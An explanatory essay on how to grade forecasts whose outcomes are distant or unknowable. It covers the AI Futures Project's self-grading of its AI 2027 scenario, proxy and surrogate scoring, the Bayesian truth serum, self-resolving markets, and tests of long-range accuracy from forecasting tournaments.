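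They consider four remedies and find drawbacks in all of them. A site could raise later rewards to make up for the delay, or correct the forecasts afterwards, but both require knowing how impatient each forecaster is. It could offer no rewards, but that removes the incentive to be accurate. They prefer to wait until a fixed date and reward everyone then. This would fit well with scoring the elapsed window. If a site paid out every January on all its forecasts, including those whose events had already happened, impatience would shrink the rewards for every outcome equally. Public credit is harder to delay, because a commentator whose bold prediction comes true early gets it that day.

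### How AI 2027's authors graded it

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to judge because it tells a story instead of giving a probability for each date. In the story, AI takes over programming and then improves itself until, by the end of 2027, it far surpasses people. Nobody can grade that ending yet, but the story also contains many predictions about 2025 and 2026.

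In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 with a "pace of progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. If the scenario has a company doubling its revenue in six months and the company takes eight, the multiplier is 0.75. The project's overall figure for 2025 was about 0.65.

| Topic | In the scenario | In reality |
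|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, though the largest training run is uncertain |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising steadily | Well behind |
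| Length of coding tasks that AI can do | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the curve |

The project also judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, the scenario correctly predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find many users. But it overestimated the leading company's advantage, which it put at three to nine months. The project estimated that the actual advantage was two months at most.

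A multiplier is useful because forecasters can use it to revise the predicted dates when progress is slower than expected. The scenario's period of explosive progress begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, those 21 months become 32, and the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

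This calculation assumes that one number can describe progress in both periods. But we may learn little from company revenues in 2025 about whether AI can run a research laboratory in 2027. A scenario could be right about every early detail and wrong about the explosion, or the reverse. The early results support the ending only if people who doubted it predicted different early results. Revenue comes closest to meeting this condition. The scenario's estimate was slightly too low, while forecasters in a survey about 2025 predicted only about half of the AGI companies' combined revenue. Both the scenario and those forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench, so that error doesn't count much against the scenario in particular.

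### How the grading choices changed the result

The 65% figure depends on how the AI Futures Project weighted the predictions. It averaged them within each topic and then across topics, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the grade, to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. The project argued, reasonably, that computing power is a less important sign of progress than what AI can do.

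The scenario included a chart of the length of coding task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability, but the project later found that the chart's curve was wrong. Progress by the end of 2025 was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central curve from the model the project had meant to use, but only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published curve. The published curve should be used to judge what the project told the public, because readers in April 2025 had no other, while the intended curve is a better guide to whether the model works.

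A forecast's grade also depends on whether its starting point was right. When the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research, partly because METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. By the end of 2025, the project's estimate of the speedup had risen only to about its original estimate for the start of the year. Suppose the scenario had said that AI would make research 1.3 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast at the end, and the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. A grade based on the level reached would show no progress beyond the scenario's starting point, while one based on improvement would show progress two-thirds as fast as predicted. In reply to a reader, the project said that this "arguably" made its grade too harsh.

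The people who made the predictions also made all these choices. They don't seem to have used them to inflate their scores on the numerical predictions, but they graded the qualitative ones more generously. In the scenario, coding agents took instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. The forecasters found little sign of this happening on a large scale, but judged the spirit of the prediction correct. One reader took the prediction of "frequently updated" models to mean models retrained every day or week, and gave it only a B or B minus.

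Outside graders have rated the scenario more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the mid-2025 predictions had come true by the end of September, only about a month late. But the scenario made its August predictions in April, so developments expected in four months took about five. That is about 0.8 times the predicted pace, fairly close to the project's own result.

Graders can limit their own freedom by saying in advance what would change each verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each rating. The prediction it rates as clearly wrong was that freely available models would fade in importance. The "too early to grade" category is useful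 in an interim review because graders don't have to count a lack of evidence as a success or a failure.

### The forecasts behind the scenario

Grading the scenario is different from grading its authors' beliefs, because the scenario moved faster than most of them expected. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median forecast of 2030 for an AI that could outdo the best programmers, which the scenario placed in early 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that his forecasts "were longer than 2027 when we published". A pace below 1 was therefore roughly what the authors expected, although people who read the scenario as a prediction could fairly count that pace as a miss.

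Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. During 2025 they moved later, closer to those of FutureSearch, whose forecasters had studied the scenario's models before publication and expected slower progress. Around the end of the year Kokotajlo gave a date of about 2030. By April 2026 his median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project defines this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code.

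In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again and found that reality seemed to be moving "about 70-90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted". The rise from 65% may partly reflect a different set of predictions. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, but also the late-2025 predictions about computing power, where the scenario had mostly done well. It also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because there was too little data.

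*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, "very on-point", and its section on the middle of the year "more of a miss". China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario, and American companies hadn't reached the level of security described there. The largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey that the authors had chosen to measure it showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better one. They may be right that the public is paying more attention, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after it contradicts her prediction should still record the miss.

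They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Their own median forecasts were further apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone must be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. This result doesn't contradict the August grade, because it concerns a single measure and the August figure was an average of many. It also depends on an estimate that METR considers very uncertain.

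If the estimate is right, it is strong evidence against the authors' model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model put the chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026 below 4%. The estimate would favour a rival model that had put the chance at 20% by at least five to one. The authors responded by moving their predicted dates earlier. All of them now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

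Revisions like these are sensible, but they make it easy to lose track of which forecast to grade. A fair record would keep every version with its date and score each one against the forecasts others made at the time. For instance, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". Suppose he means 45% and the authors mean 60%. If 2027 ends without one, the evidence will favour his forecast over theirs by about 1.4 to one. If one arrives, it will favour theirs by about 1.3 to one.

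## Can forecasters be scored with no known outcome at all?

A grader can score the elapsed window only if she knows whether the event has happened. We may never know whether a computer has conscious experiences, and most people who make forecasts about 2100 will be dead before anyone can check them. In such cases, a grader can still compare the forecasts with one another and look for contradictions.

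The same methods also save time when outcomes will eventually be known. *The forecasting proficiency test* (Telling the Future), written by a participant in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project needed nine months to do this, even with mostly short-range questions.

### Scoring against the crowd

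A proxy score replaces the unknown outcome with a stand-in, usually the crowd's forecast. If a forecaster reports $p$ and the crowd's forecast is $c$, her penalty is $(p-c)^2$, which is the Brier score with $c$ in place of the outcome. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she expects the crowd to say. If she believes an event has a 30% chance but expects the crowd to say 15%, her best report is 15%.

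Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that this score is strictly proper only if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. They accept that any real crowd is slightly biased, but think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it. They also try to reduce it. Average forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, partly because each forecaster has only some of the evidence, so they replace the average $m$ with

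$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+(1-m)^2}$$

This turns an average of 70% into 84%, and 30% into 16%.

A grader can also calculate a forecaster's expected Brier score if the crowd is right. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, give the example of a student who thinks he has a 15% chance of finishing his dissertation by the end of 2022, while a crowd of experts says 25%. His expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.85² + 0.75 × 0.15², or about 0.20. Of this, 0.01 is his proxy score, the squared distance between his forecast and the crowd's, and 0.19 is the crowd's own uncertainty. That uncertainty is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the proxy score and the expected Brier score rank forecasters in the same order. But a proxy score of 0.01 on an open question is not comparable to a Brier score of 0.01 on a settled one, because the proxy score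 leaves out the uncertainty.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a public ranking of AI systems and human forecasters that already uses proxy scores. Some of its questions come from forecasting sites and may stay open for years. Under the 2024 rules, ForecastBench scores a forecast on an open question by its squared distance from the site's crowd forecast on the previous day. Suppose an AI system gives an event a 30% chance. If the crowd forecast is 20%, the system's score is 0.01. If the crowd later moves to 60%, the score becomes 0.09, and if the event then happens, the final score is 0.49.

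Karger and colleagues defend scoring against crowd forecasts because these get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches. This defence is weaker for questions with years to run. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in 2026 that only a fraction of the questions had been settled, mostly the shortest-range ones. A system that copied the crowd would also start with a perfect proxy score. ForecastBench reduces the advantage of copying by filling in the crowd's forecast for any system that leaves one of these questions blank.

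### How well proxy scores predict accuracy

Researchers test whether proxy scores measure skill by calculating them for old questions and comparing them with accuracy on other questions. Witkowski and colleagues did this with early forecasts by 426 participants in the Good Judgment Project. When they compared pairs of forecasters on 30 questions, the one with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

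In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 of the project's forecasters over four seasons. They randomly split each person's questions in half and measured how well a proxy score on one half predicted accuracy on the other. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean the proxy was no help. The table omits minus signs because they depend only on whether a high score on the measure is good or bad.

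| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecast on each question | 0.52 |
| Tests of reasoning ability | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise | 0.00 |

A real record was the best guide, but proxy scores came fairly close and did much better than tests or self-assessment. Even a score based on first forecasts, available within days, had a correlation of 0.52.

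Himmelstein and colleagues asked 175 people to forecast 11 events in politics, economics and the COVID-19 pandemic at five different times. The person with the best proxy score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger group. Proxy scores helped mainly by filtering out people who made large errors, and were less good at separating strong forecasters from one another. They didn't make the crowd as a whole more accurate. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) did improve crowd accuracy across 14 sets of human forecasts by giving more weight to people who scored well on similar measures.

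All this evidence comes from questions that researchers could eventually settle, and half of the Good Judgment Project's questions lasted 81 days or less. The project's participants were also scored on real outcomes, so they had no reason to copy the crowd. They might have behaved differently if proxy scores had determined their rewards. In a 2025 experiment on unlikely events, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues rewarded some people based on proxy scores. Lehmann (2025) reports in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that these people were more accurate than people with no incentive, and about as accurate as people whose rewards depended on their Brier scores.

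### The Bayesian truth serum

Paying people to agree with one another discourages experts from sharing what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two strangers play a game in which they label a picture and earn a reward if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will do better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

Peer prediction tries to solve this problem by scoring people on how their answers relate to other people's, rather than on simple agreement. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004. It asks each person for an opinion and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. An opinion then earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Someone who gives answer $k$ receives

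$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k} + \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{p_j}{x_j}$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, $y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it, and $p_j$ is the share she predicted for each answer $j$. A higher score is better. The first term rewards giving an answer that is more common than people predicted, and the second penalizes predicting the shares badly.

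Suppose 100 people say whether humans will ever settle permanently on Mars, and also predict what percentage of the group will say yes. The 40 who say yes predict 40%, while the other 60 predict 20%.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Score for the opinion | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71% | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

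The minority wins because "yes" was more common than people expected. Prelec argues that this rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes there will be a Mars settlement will predict more "yes" answers than a sceptic would. She will therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, so "yes" is her best answer.

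The argument assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, updates them rationally and expects the others to be honest. The original version also needs a large group, because it compares the predicted share of each answer with the actual share. It only allows a choice between fixed answers, so a forecaster can't use it to report a 37% chance.

The truth serum is also hard to explain, so most researchers who test it simply tell people that honest answers will earn the most. In one experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but others who had to pay gave only 44%. A third group, told that honest answers would earn the most, said 47%. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" because it works whether or not anyone calculates the scores. He also considers the promise potentially deceptive, since honesty earns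 the most only if the method's assumptions hold. Weaver and Prelec did find some evidence that the scoring itself encourages honesty. When they showed people their scores without explaining them in another experiment, the participants gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names.

These experiments mostly concern facts that people know about themselves. When researchers used the method to forecast American football games, even participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

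### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides forecasters into groups at random and rewards each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. The forecasters can't see the other group's answers, so the designers hope each group will predict them by forecasting the outcome as accurately as it can. Organisers used the method in a 2022 tournament on existential risk for questions that nobody could settle in time to score the forecasts.

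Ezra Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues tested the idea in 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who each completed ten forecasting tasks. Some had no incentive to be accurate, some were paid more for being close to the truth, and some were paid more for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Lehmann reports that those paid to predict the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. They were slightly less accurate than those paid for being close to the truth, but that difference could have been due to chance. The two groups with incentives spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources.

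Lehmann points out that this experiment was closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring, because the participants had to predict the forecasts of a separate team of experts. Ordinary people may assume that superforecasters know the truth better than they do, so they have a good reason to look for the truth when predicting what superforecasters will say. Two groups of equal ability might instead settle for the obvious answer. An expert with unusual information would have little reason to use it if she doubted that the other group had it.

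In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The method is meant for questions like this, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that a government didn't adopt. The two teams gave fairly similar answers, which is reassuring about their consistency, but they could have agreed because they had read the same studies.

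### Correcting for a noisy stand-in

Surrogate scoring begins with a stand-in that is sometimes wrong and corrects for its errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do this when the error rates are known. Imagine a judge who overlooks a share $m$ of the events that happened and wrongly reports a share $f$ of those that didn't. Let $S_1$ be the Brier score that a forecast would receive if the event happened, and $S_0$ the score if it didn't. The corrected scores are

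$$\text{judge rules yes: } \frac{(1-f)S_1 - mS_0}{1-m-f} \qquad \text{judge rules no: } \frac{(1-m)S_0 - fS_1}{1-m-f}$$

Suppose a forecaster says 80%, so that $S_1$ is 0.04 and $S_0$ is 0.64. The judge misses 20% of the events that happened and wrongly reports 10% of those that did not. The forecaster's score is then −0.131 if the judge rules yes and 0.726 if the judge rules no.

| What really happened | Chance of a "yes" ruling | Average corrected score | True Brier score |
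|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | 80% | 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| It did not happen | 10% | 0.1 × (−0.131) + 0.9 × 0.726 = 0.64 | 0.64 |

The correction works on average, although it can produce scores, such as −0.131, that are impossible under the ordinary Brier rule. Without it, the forecaster would average 0.16 on events that happened, four times her true score.

The formula makes scores noisier. In this example, the two possible rulings produce scores 0.86 apart, compared with 0.60 for a perfect judge. If the judge made each kind of mistake 40% of the time, the scores would be 3.0 apart, and a grader would need many more questions to get a reliable average. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the rulings contain no information and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

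When there is no judge, Liu and Chen use another forecaster's answer instead and estimate the error rates from how often forecasters agree. They turn each probability into a yes or no by a random draw, so 70% becomes "yes" seven times in ten. They then count how often one randomly chosen forecaster says yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. Suppose 30% of events happen and forecasters have the same error rates as the judge above. One forecaster will say yes 31% of the time, two will both say yes 19.9% of the time, and three will all say yes 15.4% of the time. If their answers had nothing to do with the events, two would both say yes only 9.6% of the time. The grader can recover the error rates from the three figures if she also knows whether more or less than half of the events happened. She needs to know this because a group that got everything backwards would agree just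 as often.

Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human judgments about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices. For one set of questions about capitals, the estimated error rates matched the true ones, at 45% and 22%. For skin lesions, the estimates were 13% and 29%, well below the true rates of 29% and 43%. Liu and Chen also tested the method on a forecasting competition in which more than 1,000 people predicted over 100 geopolitical events in six months, and the participants' surrogate scores were close to their true Brier scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that a later study of 14 datasets found surrogate scores slightly better than proxy scores at identifying the top forecasters.

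The method assumes that forecasters make their mistakes independently, which is false if they read the same newspapers. It also assumes that each forecaster has the same error rates on every question, which is false if a forecaster knows more about computers than about medicine.

### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money if their forecasts prove accurate. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays traders without anyone knowing the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market closes after 20 forecasts on average.

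The last forecaster's estimate then takes the place of the outcome. If it is $r$, a forecaster who moved the market from $a$ to $b$ receives

$$r\ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

Someone who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% gains 0.16 if the last forecaster says 70% and loses 0.16 if that forecaster says 30%. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

Each part of the design removes a reason to be dishonest. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's estimates, so hers should be the best guide to the truth. Someone who forecasts just before her gains nothing by misleading her if he receives a flat fee. Because the market closes at random, forecasters don't know in advance whether they will receive that fee, so they still have a reason to take care.

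Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each forecaster's best strategy if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk and begin with the same beliefs. They also assume that, given the true outcome, each forecaster's information is independent of the others'. Under these conditions, a long series of forecasts will accumulate enough evidence to be used in place of the outcome. In practice, if 20 forecasters have all read the same report, the later ones add little to what the first one knew, and the last may be confident only because the other 19 have repeated the same information.

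### Finding contradictions

A grader can sometimes find a mistake without comparing forecasters at all. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Someone who gives 1% as both the risk in each year and the risk over the century must be wrong about at least one of them. A risk of 1% per century is only about 0.01% per year. Her answers are consistent, though, if she gives 1% for this year alone and thinks the rest of the century will be almost perfectly safe.

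The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that, for any set of contradictory probabilities, some consistent set will get a better Brier score whatever happens. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that a fusion power station will supply a city by 2030, but only a 20% chance that one will do so by 2040. These probabilities contradict each other, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2040. The nearest consistent forecast, 25% for both dates, would score better whatever happens.

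| When it happens | Total penalty for 30% and 20% | Total penalty for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Between 2030 and 2040 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Not by 2040 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

The second forecast scores better in every row, so a grader can say today that it is better, without knowing anything about fusion. She can also measure how contradictory a set of forecasts is by its distance from the nearest consistent set. ForecastBench's questions for AI systems would make such checks easy, because half of them take two events and ask for the probability that both happen, that neither happens, and that each happens without the other. These four probabilities should add up to 100%.

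Consistent people also tend to be more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an 18-item test of consistency whose scores had a correlation of 0.50 with forecasting accuracy. Another test, which includes questions that have no correct answer and records who skips them, had a correlation of 0.46. But consistency is easy to fake once forecasters know they will be checked for it. It also doesn't show that the forecasts are right. Someone who puts a risk at 1% a year and 63% a century is consistent, but the true risk could be a hundred times smaller.

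A grader can apply similar logic to a group. Suppose five people each give a 90% confidence range for the year when AI will do most office work. Their ranges are 2027–2029, 2028–2031, 2030–2036, 2035–2050 and 2045–2080. No year is in more than two ranges, so at least three of the five people will be wrong whatever happens. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini used this kind of reasoning in a 2025 analysis of forecasts about AI.

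One such question doesn't prove that the five are overconfident, because well-calibrated people are sometimes wrong together. If each person's ranges contained the truth 90% of the time, the five would make an average of half a mistake per question, so they could make three or more mistakes on at most one question in six. If their ranges conflict this badly on question after question, some of them must be overconfident, though the check can't show which ones. The five would also have passed the check if they had all said 2027–2029, even if the true date were 2060.

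### When dishonesty pays just as well

If everyone in a proxy-scoring contest agrees to answer 0% to every question, they will all get perfect scores, and anyone who breaks the agreement will do worse. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Honesty is often an equilibrium too, but the scoring rule alone can't determine which one people will choose. Similarly, reviewers rewarded for agreeing with each other could decide to reject every paper.

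People do find these strategies. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Alice Gao and colleagues used a simple form of peer prediction to pay online workers over many rounds. The workers soon began coordinating on false answers that paid more, and they answered less honestly than workers paid a flat fee. The experiment made cheating unusually easy because the researchers displayed the possible payments and let people learn from repeated play. Telling the truth also took no effort. Forecasters who have to research a difficult question might do less work for a flat fee, so peer prediction could compare better there.

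The newer designs are meant to make collusion unprofitable. If everyone always says yes, Liu and Chen's estimated error rates add up to 100%, and their method pays nothing. With enough questions and forecasters, honesty is the best strategy under their method whichever strategies the others use, as long as the others' answers contain some information and each person behaves the same way on every question. In a self-resolving market, people who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, because they haven't changed it. But Srinivasan and colleagues prove only that honesty is an equilibrium. If everyone expected the last forecaster to say 99% regardless of the evidence, saying 99% would be everyone's best strategy.

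Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend them yet. He thinks simpler methods would be easier to test, because an incentive that people don't understand can't influence them as intended.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Honest forecasters can all make the same mistake without colluding. Suppose 99 people give a breakthrough a 5% chance and one expert gives it 60%. If the proxy score is the squared distance from the crowd's median of 5%, the expert scores 0.30 and the others score 0, where lower is better. If the breakthrough then happens, her Brier score is 0.16 and theirs is 0.90, so the proxy score ranked the most accurate forecaster last. This is a serious risk for forecasts about AI, since most forecasters have recently underestimated its progress.

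The other methods have the same weakness. The truth serum can reward a minority, but only for holding an opinion that is more common than people predicted. The fusion forecaster could remove her contradiction and still be wrong about both dates. Surrogate scoring can correct for some biases in a crowd. In Liu and Chen's data on art prices, people were wrong about one class of pictures more than 60% of the time, and the method detected this because they made those mistakes independently. If everyone had followed the same misleading price guide, they would have agreed on every picture, and the method would have put their error rate at zero.

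Designers of proxy scores reply that a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a forecaster's distance from the crowd is useful evidence when nothing better is available. They can also choose a better crowd, such as a team of superforecasters. Both replies are reasonable for the kinds of questions on which researchers have tested proxy scores, because crowds had done well on them before. Nobody has comparable evidence that a crowd's forecasts about a new technology in 2060 would be accurate.

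A few real outcomes would help more than a better crowd. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. If an inspector could examine one secret training run in ten, chosen at random after the forecasts were in, forecasters would do best to be honest about all ten. They would also lose points for a shared mistake whenever the inspector picked a run they had misjudged.

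## Can a distant forecast be judged by the forecaster's record or reasoning?

People who make forecasts about 2100 usually make some about next year too, and a grader can soon check those. Doing well on them seems a natural reason to trust a forecaster more about 2100, though she may still have no special insight into the distant future. A grader can also look for weak steps in her argument, but a careful argument can still lead to a false conclusion. Researchers have had only a few chances to test how much either kind of evidence is worth.

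### The existential-risk tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on one of these subjects. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

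Four of the outcomes concerned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
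| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters missed by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast by 3.7 to one. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because they all reflect the same progress in language models.

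The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

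Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual didn't beat either "no change" or "the trend continues". "No change" would have failed badly on the AI questions, but it did well overall because many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not the trend.

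The organisers also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their beliefs about the risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck, 38 may be too few to reveal a modest correlation. The participants were also nearly all capable forecasters, so there was less difference in skill to detect. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-range forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

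In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. This is another reason why the early results couldn't settle the argument about AI. If the worried and the unworried expected much the same in 2024, nothing that happened that year could favour either side. The two sides also spent four months exchanging arguments, with rewards for good ones, and neither changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong.

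More of the questions resolve in 2030, and the groups disagree sharply on some of them. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one if he doesn't.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

A longer test comes from political forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his study of expert judgment. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 potential nuclear powers would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or borders would move. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022,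 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

They chose these subjects because change is rare but does happen, which gives a long-range forecaster a chance of success. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 possible border changes and secessions took place. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. "Experts" are people who said they had worked or published on the subject, and the others were well-educated specialists in other fields.

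| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts beat both the other forecasters and a forecast of "no change" at 10 and 25 years. They also beat a baseline that assigned every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, expertise made no difference, although both groups beat the baselines.

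Accuracy fell with distance in both fields, but errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear proliferation. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured how well forecasters distinguished between countries using AUC. For nuclear proliferation, this is the chance that the forecasts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The nuclear experts scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while the other forecasters fell from 93% to 89%. For borders, the score fell from 86% to 75%.

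On average, the experts gave North Korea a 72% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, while the generalists gave it 52%. The experts gave Saudi Arabia 6% and Taiwan 1%, compared with 14% and 7% from the generalists. The political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists had assumed that any country with dangerous neighbours and enough money would want a bomb. The experts may have paid more attention to sanctions and domestic politics, which stop many such countries from pursuing one. Another political scientist, Daniel Treisman, argued that expertise helps most when a process is regular enough to have rules but not so regular that everyone knows them. Building a bomb requires a fairly short list of things, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

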